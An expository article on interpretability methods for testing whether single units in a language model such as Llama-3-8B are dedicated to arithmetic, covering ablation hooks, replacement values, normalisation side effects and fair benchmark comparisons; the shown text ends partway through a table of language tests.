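# Testing for a "math neuron": ablating single units of a language model and comparing the damage to arithmetic and to general language

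## What is switched off, and what question the test asks

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The same network does arithmetic and writes prose. To test whether some part of it serves arithmetic in particular, researchers can switch off, or ablate, that part by replacing its value with one that carries no information about the current input, then measure what gets worse. A unit is any single part of a model that can be ablated. If ablating one unit ruins the model's arithmetic but leaves its general use of language more or less intact, people sometimes call the unit a "math neuron". The name implies that the unit is dedicated to arithmetic, which is a strong claim. Whether a result supports that claim depends on where the unit sits in the model and what ablating it removes from the computation.

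### One sum on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers that repeatedly update a set of vectors. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces the prompt "226 - 68 =" through Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that is small by today's standards and widely used in this research. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a vocabulary of about 128,000 words, word fragments and symbols. Whole numbers up to about 1,000 take one token each, so the prompt has four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The correct next token is 158.

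An embedding table gives each token a vector of 4,096 numbers. From then on the model keeps one such vector per token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. If $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its feed-forward part, then

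$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

and $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each of the 32 heads in a layer computes how much weight to give the current token and each earlier one, then adds a linear function of their vectors to the current token's stream. Addition depends on this step because the model produces its answer at the equals sign, where the vector initially contains no information about 226 or 68. Nikankin and colleagues found three heads used in all four basic operations: one in layer 16 copies the first number to the last position, one in layer 15 copies the second, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. Later work is consistent with this. *All for One* (2025), which cut the last token off from the others one layer at a time, also points to layers 15 and 16 of the same model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*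 (2026) decoded intermediate vectors into tokens. The first operand was the top prediction after some attention step in 49% of cases and the second in 45%, but neither was the top prediction after any feed-forward step.

The feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the answer off the vectors at every layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards, where the circuit the researchers had identified consists almost entirely of MLPs. They concluded that these MLPs write the answer into the stream. A final matrix (the unembedding) turns the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model gets the sum right if 158 has the highest probability.

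### Four things called a neuron

Researchers use the word "neuron" for at least four different parts of a language model. The table shows how many of each Llama-3-8B has, based on the dimensions Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Part | Where it sits | Number in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | One coordinate of the residual stream | 4,096, running through all 32 layers |
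| MLP neuron | One activation inside an MLP layer, before the layer's output projection | 14,336 per layer, 458,752 in all |
| Attention-head channel | One coordinate of a head's result, before the head's output matrix | 128 per head, 131,072 in all |
| Weight | One entry in one of the model's matrices | About 8 billion |

The loose use of "neuron" causes confusion. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3-8B as having 4,096 neurons per layer, which is the number of hidden dimensions. Nikankin and colleagues use the word only for MLP neurons, and each layer has three and a half times as many of those. A claim that "one neuron" controls arithmetic is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which of the four the researchers switched off.

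### What a removal takes away

For an MLP neuron the answer is exact. Let $x$ be the token's residual vector after the rescaling step that precedes each MLP layer. Neuron $n$ has two input vectors, $g_n$ and $u_n$, and one output vector, $v_n$, each 4,096 numbers long. Its activation is

$$h_n = \sigma(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the output of the whole layer is a weighted sum of output vectors:

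$$m = \sum_{n=1}^{14{,}336} h_n v_n .$$

Now hold neuron $k$ at some constant $c$. The layer's output becomes $m - (h_k - c)\,v_k$. Ablation thus shifts the stream along a single direction, $v_k$, which training has fixed and which is the same for every prompt. Only the size of the shift depends on the input, and where $h_k$ happens to equal $c$ nothing changes at all. (Common choices for $c$ are zero and the neuron's average; one can also substitute its value on another input.)

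Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, one of the worked examples in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, is highly active on subtraction prompts whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Setting it to zero on "226 - 68 =" removes a small boost to the logit of the correct answer, 158, and the same boost to 157 and 171. Other neurons raise the logit of 158 for other reasons, so the model may well still answer correctly. Later layers also take the altered residual stream as input, and their response can enlarge or cancel the effect. Arithmetic prompts cannot show whether the neuron is also active on a recipe or a legal contract, so the test also measures damage to general language.

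Like an MLP neuron, an attention-head channel multiplies a fixed output vector, but its value is a mixture drawn from the current and earlier tokens. A weight is much smaller than either unit. Each MLP neuron has 12,288 weights, and deleting one removes a single term from a single product.

Ablating a hidden dimension affects more of the model than ablating the other kinds of unit. At the end of layer 20, one coordinate of the residual stream is the sum of contributions from the embedding, 640 attention heads and 286,720 MLP neurons. Overwriting the coordinate discards all of these contributions and passes the altered value to every later layer. Large damage from ablating a hidden dimension is therefore much weaker evidence of a specialised part than equal damage from ablating one MLP neuron.

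### Why a single coordinate might mean something, or nothing

Interpretability researchers describe what a model represents in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "this number is even". They usually picture a feature as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with a single coordinate.

A set of coordinates is a privileged basis if something in the architecture or training encourages features to align with it. MLP activations have one because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately. In theory, the residual stream has none. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The same argument applies to the channels inside an attention head, where a matching change to the output matrix cancels a rotation of the values.

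In practice, however, a few hidden dimensions in large transformers are known to carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They ruled out normalisation and, less firmly, rounding error, and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus then trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. Only the Adam version developed the outliers. A hidden dimension can therefore be special, but one with huge values need not represent arithmetic or anything else in particular.

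MLP neurons look like more promising candidates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the parts that make verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they chose among MLP activations than among the coordinates of the MLP's output. The task was grammar, so the result applies to arithmetic only by analogy.

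Even with a privileged basis, a model can have more features to represent than it has dimensions. In superposition, it represents them along directions that partly overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks. The simplest example, used in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), is three colours represented in two dimensions.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that fires for many unrelated features. Superposition can produce such neurons because, when there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron. However, the toy networks also developed neurons with a single meaning, so we cannot tell what a particular neuron does just from the presence of superposition in its layer. Researchers still dispute how common single-meaning neurons are in real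 models. Both effects can make the results of an ablation misleading. Removing one neuron takes away only a fraction of a feature that is spread over many neurons, while removing a polysemantic neuron can damage unrelated abilities.

### From lesions to a formula

The method comes from the study of brains. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts how the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and found that animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance. In the best-known human case, studied by Brenda Milner and colleagues, patient H.M. developed severe amnesia after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* says the main strength of such evidence is that it is causal, since a deficit that follows damage to a region implies that the healthy region played a crucial role in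 the lost ability.

Doctors once regarded the loss of calculation after brain damage as part of aphasia, the loss of language. Henschen gave it a separate name, acalculia, and Berger then distinguished a primary form, in which arithmetic itself fails, from a secondary form, in which arithmetic fails because language, attention or reading has failed (*Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances*). The math-neuron test has to make a similar distinction, because an ablation that leaves a language model unable to process any text will also make it get 226 - 68 wrong.

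Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, applied single-unit ablation systematically to networks that classify images. They held units at zero, one after another, and found that units that respond mainly to one class did not matter more than the rest. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and -0.428 in a larger one for photographs. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides part of the damage, because some units matter a good deal for particular classes, and more than randomly chosen directions do. For arithmetic, these findings mean that a unit's activity during sums does not show that the model needs it, and that the damage has to be measured separately for each ability.

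So let $S_A$ be a model's score on arithmetic and $S_L$ its score on general language, with higher meaning better. Write $M$ for the intact model and $M_u$ for the model without unit $u$. The test computes two drops and their difference:

$$D_A(u) = S_A(M) - S_A(M_u)$$

$$D_L(u) = S_L(M) - S_L(M_u)$$

$$\Delta(u) = D_A(u) - D_L(u)$$

The subtraction makes sense only if both scores are on a common scale, such as accuracy or the log-probability of the correct answer. A positive $D_A$ means the unit is necessary for arithmetic in the limited sense that the model does worse without it. A positive $\Delta$ means the arithmetic score fell more than the language score, which can easily happen even if the unit has no special role in arithmetic, because arithmetic may be the more fragile ability. The drop counts as selective when $\Delta(u)$ is larger than it is for control units matched to the candidate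 on layer and activation size.

Ablation can test whether a set of neurons is necessary for a task or whether it is sufficient. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tested necessity with a knockout experiment, which removes the set and leaves the rest of the model alone. It also ran a keep-only experiment, which removes every other neuron in the late MLP layers to test whether the chosen set can do the task without them. The math-neuron test is a knockout of a single neuron.

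Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used the same comparison on 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they ablated the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most to it, then tested the model on all the other tasks. Ablating neurons chosen for a formal reasoning task lowered accuracy by 32.0% on other formal tasks and by 3.0% on tasks from other domains, so $\Delta$ is 29.0. Ablating language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by under 0.5% elsewhere. This is good evidence that formal reasoning and language are partly separate in large models, but it is not evidence for single math neurons, because 0.1% of even a small model like Llama-3-8B is about 459 neurons, and "formal reasoning" here includes logic and computer code as well as arithmetic.

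### Sums are not word problems

In this test, arithmetic means carrying out a calculation that the prompt spells out. Mathematical reasoning is broader, and its benchmarks usually consist of word problems. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) separates the two skills that such problems combine. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. To find her pay, a model has to form the expression 12 × 50/60 and then calculate that it equals 10. When Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models had to answer without written steps, they made more errors in calculating than in finding the expression. Writing out the steps raised accuracy on the pure calculations by 58.7 percentage points on average, and on finding the expression in symbols by only 6.7.

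The two skills, working out which calculation a problem needs and doing it, also occur at different depths. On simple word problems in Llama-3-8B, Cheng and colleagues found that the operation (such as addition) reaches the last token around layers 13 and 14, the numbers reach it at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins in the MLPs at layer 18. Ablating a unit at any of these stages could lower a word-problem score, as could ablating a unit that helps the model read the story. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* found a shared set of late MLP neurons that bare sums, code and word problems all depend on. But a lower score on word problems alone doesn't show which skill was lost, so a claim about a math neuron also needs a test on bare sums like "226 - 68 =".

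## How to remove a unit: the place, the tokens and the replacement value

Researchers usually ablate a unit with a hook, a short function that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen point and can change the values there. They have to decide where to put the hook, at which tokens it should change the unit's value, and what the new value should be. Each of these decisions can change the result.

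### Before or after the output projection

Each MLP neuron has its own activation until the output projection, the matrix that combines all the activations into the layer's output. Coordinate $k$ of that output is a sum over all the neurons, $m_k = \sum_n h_n v_{n,k}$, where $h_n$ is neuron $n$'s activation and $v_{n,k}$ is entry $k$ of its output vector. Setting $m_k$ to zero by mistake, instead of $h_k$, removes a small part of every neuron's output, while 4,095 of the 4,096 entries that neuron $k$ contributes still reach the stream. A hook that indexes neuron 12,439 in the layer's output will crash, because the output has only 4,096 coordinates, but the mistake is easy to miss with neuron 1,200 because the hook will run and return a plausible number.

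Attention layers have the same trap, because they join the results of all their heads end to end and then mix them with an output projection of their own. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a hook on the wrong side of this projection in existing code, and its results were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct hook. For heads and MLP neurons alike, the hook has to change the input of the projection:

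```
# Ablate MLP neuron n in layer L
# h: activations, with shape [prompt, token, 14336]

function replace_neuron(h):
    h = copy(h)
    h[:, positions, n] = c
    return h

attach replace_neuron to the INPUT of layer L's output projection
```

Here `positions` lists the tokens to change and `c` is the replacement value. Published studies do not all use the same side of the projection. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work comparing neurons with learned features used the MLP's outputs. The "neurons" in that work were therefore not the units that this code removes.

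### One layer or every layer

A hidden dimension needs a different hook, because it is a coordinate of the residual stream itself:

```
# Ablate hidden dimension k
# r: residual stream, with shape [prompt, token, 4096]

function replace_dimension(r):
    r = copy(r)
    r[:, positions, k] = c
    return r

one layer:    attach replace_dimension to the stream after layer L
every layer:  attach it to the embedding, and to the stream after
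              every attention step and every MLP step
```

The one-layer version removes what the coordinate holds at that depth, but later layers go on adding to it. If the hook sets coordinate $k$ to $c$ after layer $L$, its value at the end of the model is

$$r_k^{(32)} = c + \sum_{i=L+1}^{32} \left(a_k^{(i)} + m_k^{(i)}\right),$$

where $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of layer $i$'s attention and MLP. Suppose that a coordinate helps to carry the first number of a sum, which reaches the last token around layer 16. Ablating the coordinate at the last token after layer 10 would do no harm, because attention has not yet copied the number there. Ablating it after layer 16 might do a lot.

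One-layer ablation tests whether the model uses the coordinate's value at one depth, while every-layer ablation tests whether the model can do without the coordinate altogether. Every-layer ablation is much more drastic. In Llama-3-8B it means overwriting the value in 65 places: once after the embedding and twice in each of the 32 layers. A hook only at the end of each layer isn't enough, because the layer's MLP could still read what its attention step had just written. A report of damage from "ablating dimension $k$" is hard to interpret unless it lists the ablated layers.

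This choice does not arise for an MLP neuron. The model computes its activation once per token, and no later layer writes to it.

### Every token or only the last

A hook can change a unit at every token or only at some. Arora and colleagues treat one neuron at two token positions as two separate parts of a circuit.

For bare sums, the last token matters most. *All for One* tested a cut-down Llama-3-8B in which the last token could take information from the other tokens in only two layers. This model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model got right, and 85.4% of the two-number ones. Ablating a late MLP neuron only at the equals sign should therefore capture most of its effect on these sums. However, the cut-down model solved only 0.5% of simple addition word problems and 0.1% of additions in Python code, so the earlier tokens or the other layers must matter more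 for those tasks. A last-token ablation can also miss the effect of an early-layer neuron that helps the model process a number such as "226" at that number's own position.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, depends on the prediction at every token. Ablating a unit only at the last token of a 1,000-token passage changes one prediction in 1,000, so the measured damage to language will be tiny whatever the unit does. To compare arithmetic with language, the researcher should use the same rule for both, and the natural one is to ablate at every token. Ablating only at the last token of the sums can then help to show where the damage to arithmetic comes from.

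Removing a unit at every token also removes it at the first, which is often a start marker. Many attention heads give this marker a large share of their attention, and *All for One* reports that performance collapsed when other tokens could not attend to it. A unit that matters only at the first token may be part of this general mechanism, so it is worth repeating the test with the unit left intact at that token.

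Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into single digits, so a three-digit answer takes three predictions, and a last-token hook has to act on each of them. When prompts of different lengths are run in one batch, the software pads the shorter ones, so the last position in the array may be padding instead of the equals sign.

### What to put in the unit's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement does not depend on the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total, as is replacement with an optimised constant. Adding noise to the original value is not, because some of the original information can remain.

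Suppose a unit has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ on the test prompts, and that the mean and resampled values come from prompts of the same kind. The average squared change in the unit's value then follows directly:

| Method | New value | Average squared change | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $s^2 + \mu^2$ | Zero is a normal resting value for this unit |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $s^2$ | Later layers can handle the average normally |
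| Resample | The unit's value on another input | $2s^2$ | The other input is unrelated but suitable |
| Noise | The old value plus noise with standard deviation $t$ | $t^2$ | The noise is strong enough to hide the old value |
| Optimised constant | The constant $c^*$ that does least harm | $s^2 + (c^*-\mu)^2$ | The researcher fitted $c^*$ on separate data |

If a unit's activation averages 0 with a standard deviation of 2, zero and mean ablation both change it by an average squared amount of 4, and resampling changes it by 8. If the activation averages 300 with the same spread, the results for mean ablation and resampling stay the same, but the result for zero ablation rises to 90,004. The choice of replacement value can therefore matter a great deal for one unit and hardly at all for another, although a large change need not do much damage, because it may have little effect on later layers.

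Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a unit's value can hurt the model. Deletion removes information the model needs, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. Zeroing neuron 12,439 on "226 - 68 =" is deletion, since the neuron supports the right answer there. On "900 - 200 =", the neuron should be inactive, but a value resampled from "226 - 68 =" would add support for a range of wrong answers. Any resulting error would be due to spoofing, since the neuron had nothing useful to contribute to that subtraction.

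*Causal scrubbing* describes a method for testing explanations of model behavior, and its appendix argues for resampling. It says that zero and the mean can both be values that the unit never takes in practice, with unpredictable effects on performance, and that a constant also removes variation that the model may depend on. A resampled value is one that the unit really had on some input, but it may not fit the rest of the current computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) lists causal scrubbing among the methods that introduce unnatural internal states. It is unclear how often this misleads researchers. In related patching experiments, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on later neurons working outside their usual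 range.

Li and Janson replace the unit's output with the constant that does the least harm. No other total ablation can do better on average, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants. They tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as the mean, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero. Most of the damage measured with the usual methods was therefore due to spoofing. Heads and blocks have many output values, so the gap may well be smaller for a single neuron.

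*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes how to find such a constant. It starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent on the task loss, for up to 1,000 steps of 20 examples each, stopping early if the loss on separate validation data no longer improves. For one neuron, trying a few dozen values would probably work as well. In a math-neuron test, however, the best constant for sums may not be the best for prose. Fitting the constant to sums and using it for both minimises the damage to arithmetic but not to language, which can hide a real difference between the two. It is fairer to fit a separate constant for each task and report doing so.

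Mean ablation has a similar problem, because the mean depends on which prompts are averaged. If a neuron averages 5 on sums and 0 on prose, replacing its activation with 5 during sums removes the differences between one sum and another but keeps any signal that the prompt is a sum. Replacing it with 0 removes that signal too. Using 5 during prose would falsely signal arithmetic in every sentence. The choice of prompts can matter a lot, as *All for One* found when it replaced the whole residual stream in the early layers with an average. Accuracy stayed high when the average came from prompts of the same arithmetic form, but fell to zero when it came from random tokens.

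In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally prefer to take the replacement value from a chosen, similar prompt, because this lets the researcher change one property and keep the others fixed. For example, patching from "226 - 70 =" into "226 - 68 =" can reveal units that deal with the second number, but not units that respond equally to both prompts. This makes the method more suitable for finding out what a unit does than for measuring everything the model loses without it.

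Heimersheim and Nanda are more sceptical about Gaussian noise, which researchers have mostly added to the embeddings of a prompt. Its success depends heavily on the strength of the noise. They cite a finding from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) that a model could still recover the right answer when the noise was slightly weaker than in the original method. If the noise added to a single unit has the same standard deviation as the unit's own values, the old and new values still have a correlation of about 0.7, so the unit is only partly removed.

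### Comparisons of the methods

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared several replacements directly. They ablated random sets of attention-head channels, from 10% of them up to all, and measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was right. They also tried "peak" ablation, which uses the unit's most common value. These are the accuracies with half of the channels ablated:

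| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resample, three versions | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

Replacing values with zero or the mean gave similar results, as expected, because most of these channels have values centred near zero. Resampling did far more damage, but the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which don't represent ordinary prompts well. The ranking of the methods also varied between models. With 90% of channels ablated in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zero gave the highest accuracy. Removing half of all channels is also very different from removing one unit, so the study doesn't show which replacement is best for a math-neuron test.

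In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) set to zero MLP neurons that seemed specific to one language in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. Perplexity rose significantly, but accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another never fell by more than 1.6 percentage points. They took this as a sign that setting a neuron to zero may not be an effective way to deactivate it.

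Their results support the narrower conclusion that the mismatch between perplexity and task performance holds for some tasks and neurons but not for others. On a second task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, zeroing neurons chosen by one method cut the share of exact answers by 9 to 33 points, while zeroing those chosen by another method cut it by at most 5. A model can also get worse at predicting text in general and still choose correctly among three labels. Setting neurons to their mean sometimes did more damage than setting them to zero. In one Vietnamese test of Mistral Nemo, exact answers stayed at 39% when the neurons were set to zero but fell to 11% when they were set to their mean on Wikipedia text.

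### When zero is an abnormal value

Zero is usually a reasonable replacement value for an MLP neuron in Llama. The neuron's activation is a product of two factors, one of which is close to zero whenever its input is strongly negative, so the activation is often near zero anyway. Hidden dimensions have no such default value. Heimersheim and Nanda write that there is "no special meaning" to an activation being zero.

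An unusual replacement value can disturb later parts of the model that use it, even when the unit is irrelevant to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive for this reason, and the researchers had to keep more of the model intact to preserve performance.

The effect of the replacement value is clearest in the few hidden dimensions with enormous values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that setting these values to zero ruined the models it tested, while setting them to their means did no harm. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, zeroing the values raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.07 to 6,249, but replacing them with their means left it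 at 9.07. The researchers computed separate means for first tokens and for other tokens, because the values differ greatly in scale between the two. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, even zeroing the values raised perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23.

The LLaMA result shows that the model needs the large values but not their variation across inputs, so they work much like a constant built into the network. If a supposed math neuron shows the same pattern, with severe damage under zero ablation and none under mean ablation, the damage is not evidence that the unit carries information about particular sums.

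### A side effect of normalisation

Part of the damage from removing a large value can come from the way the model rescales its vectors. In Llama, a step called RMSNorm precedes every attention and MLP step and also the final readout. It divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{4{,}096}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

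Here $\gamma_i$ is a learned multiplier and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Consider a vector in which one coordinate is 300 and the other 4,095 have a root mean square of 1. Leaving out $\epsilon$, the root mean square of the whole vector is

$$\sqrt{\frac{300^2 + 4{,}095}{4{,}096}} \approx 4.8.$$

If the researcher sets the large coordinate to zero, the root mean square falls from about 4.8 to almost exactly 1. RMSNorm divides by this value, so every other coordinate comes out about 4.8 times larger, even though the hook changed only the large one.

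Zeroing an ordinary coordinate, with a value of 1, in the same vector enlarges the others by only about 0.0005%. Without the outlier, it would enlarge them by 0.012%, and the ablated coordinate would have to be about 29 to enlarge them by 10%. The replacement value also matters, since changing the outlier from 300 to a mean of 298 enlarges the others by only 0.6%.

The rescaling makes the model more confident at the final readout. If the right answer's logit is one higher than that of the only other likely answer, the right answer has a probability of 73%. Multiplying that gap by 4.8 raises the probability to about 99%. When the model favors a wrong answer, that answer's probability rises in the same way. The effects in earlier layers are harder to predict because the larger inputs pass through attention and the MLPs' nonlinear functions.

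Some MLP neurons also act mainly through normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes last-layer neurons that change how confident a model is but rarely change its top prediction. They write mostly in directions that the readout ignores, but this alters the scale of the whole vector. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Mean ablation increased the original model's loss but had no effect in a version they had retrained to work without normalisation. Ablating such a neuron could therefore lower the log-probability of correct sums even if the neuron does no arithmetic.

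Researchers can check for this side effect by saving the divisors from the intact run and using them in the ablated run. If most of the damage disappears, it came through the rescaling. A simple alternative for a hidden dimension is to set its multiplier $\gamma_k$ to zero in every RMSNorm. Later steps then receive nothing from that dimension, but its value still counts in the divisor. Neither version should replace the ordinary ablation, because rescaling is part of how the model works. Baroni and colleagues found that estimates with a fixed divisor missed the true direct effects of GPT-2 small's attention heads by an average of 49%.

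### Checking the code

An ablation that hits the wrong target still produces a number, so the code needs its own tests. Huang's study includes several that run automatically before the experiment. They check that the hook zeroes the requested slice, that it leaves every other channel at that point unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. The following checks apply the same idea to the two hooks above:

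- Replace the unit with its own current value. The output should not change at all. If it does, the hook is altering something else, such as the number format.
- For an MLP neuron, compare the layer's output before and after ablation. The difference should be $(c - h_n)\,v_n$, apart from rounding. This catches a hook on the wrong side of the projection.
- For a hidden dimension, print its value after each layer. In a one-layer ablation it should equal $c$ at the chosen layer and usually move away from it later. In an every-layer ablation it should equal $c$ throughout.
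- When ablating only at the last token, check that the vectors of all earlier tokens are unchanged. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so any difference means that the hook has changed the wrong positions.
- Remove the hook and run the original prompts again, with the same batch size and numerical precision. The logits should match the saved ones exactly.

The last check matters most when a script tests thousands of units in a loop. If the script doesn't remove each hook before adding the next, the hundredth result will show the effect of ablating 100 units, and ablating units later in the list will seem to do more damage. Some researchers set weights to zero instead of using hooks. Zeroing the neuron's whole output vector has the same effect as zero ablation at every token. These researchers have to restore the weights from a saved copy after each test, and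 should compare the logits again before the next one.

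## How to measure arithmetic and general language fairly

Even with a correct hook, an ablation can falsely appear to damage arithmetic selectively if the arithmetic and language tests differ in more than their subject. An arithmetic test usually requires the model to read numbers and format its answer as well as calculate. A language test may be so easy, or average over so many tokens, that damage to the model hardly changes the score. Either problem can make $\Delta$, the difference between the drops on the two tests, large for a unit that plays no part in calculation.

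### Four ways to pose a sum

| Form | Example | What it needs besides calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Bare sum | 226 - 68 = | Reading and writing digits |
| Number words | Two hundred twenty-six minus sixty-eight equals | Knowing the number words, and often writing an answer of several tokens |
| Code | `print(226 - 68)` | Recognising a program and predicting its output |
| Word problem | A shop has 226 apples and sells 68. How many are left? | Understanding the story and choosing the operation |

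Bare problems such as "226 - 68 =" make the best main test because they require the fewest other skills. Other forms of the same problem help show what kind of ability was lost. If ablating a unit harms performance on "226 - 68 =" but not on the same problem written in words, the unit may process digits or the minus sign rather than subtraction itself.

Researchers often use GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, as their only measure of mathematics. Its problems take two to eight steps, which models usually write out, and an error at any step can make the final answer wrong. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from several models. One damaged model correctly worked out that Gary has 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day, but then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364.

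Cheng and colleagues separate arithmetic slips from failures to understand the story by posing each problem in four ways: as the original story, as a bare expression, as the story with a request for the expression only, and as that same request with letters in place of numbers. If an ablation lowers scores on the original story and the bare expression but not on the other two versions, the model has probably lost some ability to calculate. If it lowers scores for finding the expression but not for evaluating it, the unit is a poor candidate for a math neuron.

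### Failures to read, copy or format numbers

A model can fail at sums because it has trouble with the notation. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, wrote 336 sums in 20 less common numeral scripts, such as Thai and Bengali, and gave them to four large models. They tested reading separately by asking the models to convert numerals into ordinary digits. The models converted 77–92% of them correctly on average, but their accuracy on the sums fell by about 66–87%. Of the prompt changes the researchers tried, adding a list that matched each unfamiliar digit to an ordinary one helped most.

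These models could calculate and could mostly read the numerals, but they often failed to do both at once. Ablating a unit that connects a notation to the calculation could have a similar effect, so a reading test alone cannot rule out a notation problem. It is safer to also pose the same sums in both digits and words.

A test of arithmetic also needs a control task in which the answer is a number that the model only has to copy from the question. For this, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used questions such as "Paul has 5 pens and 12 apples. How many pens does Paul have?" They patched activations from one question into another in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and measured the effect on the answer. MLPs in the later half of the model, at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect on arithmetic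 (on a logarithmic scale) but only 8.7% on copying.

Stolfo and colleagues then ranked the 4,096 coordinates of one late MLP's output by their effect on each task. The top 400 for sums in digits and the top 400 for sums in words had 50% in common. The overlap between either kind of sum and copying was 22–23%, and chance alone would give 9.8%. So most of the coordinates that mattered for sums were not among the most important for copying, but some were, and only a copying test can identify them. (These coordinates lie after the output projection, so they are not MLP neurons in the sense used here.)

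Formatting errors are easier to handle, provided someone reads the model's answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models to count items and report the total in different formats. When asked for a bare integer, Claude Sonnet 5 gave one in 159 of 160 replies. For each of three other formats, it gave the requested format alone in only 12 to 40 of 160 replies, because it usually stated the integer first and then converted it. Three smaller models, asked for four spaced digits, wrote totals such as "0 0 0 11". A strict grader would mark many correct counts as wrong. In an ablation study, the researcher should save the raw answers, extract the number wherever it appears, and report separately how often the model broke the format.

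### Tests of general language

No single test covers general language, and the common ones differ in what they can miss:

| Test | What the researcher scores | Main weakness in this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The probability of every token in ordinary text | Damage to a rare kind of token almost disappears in the average |
| Grammar pairs, such as BLiMP | Which of two nearly identical sentences the model finds more probable | It covers only grammar, and strong models often score near 100% |
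| HellaSwag | Which of four endings best continues a short passage | The model never has to write anything |
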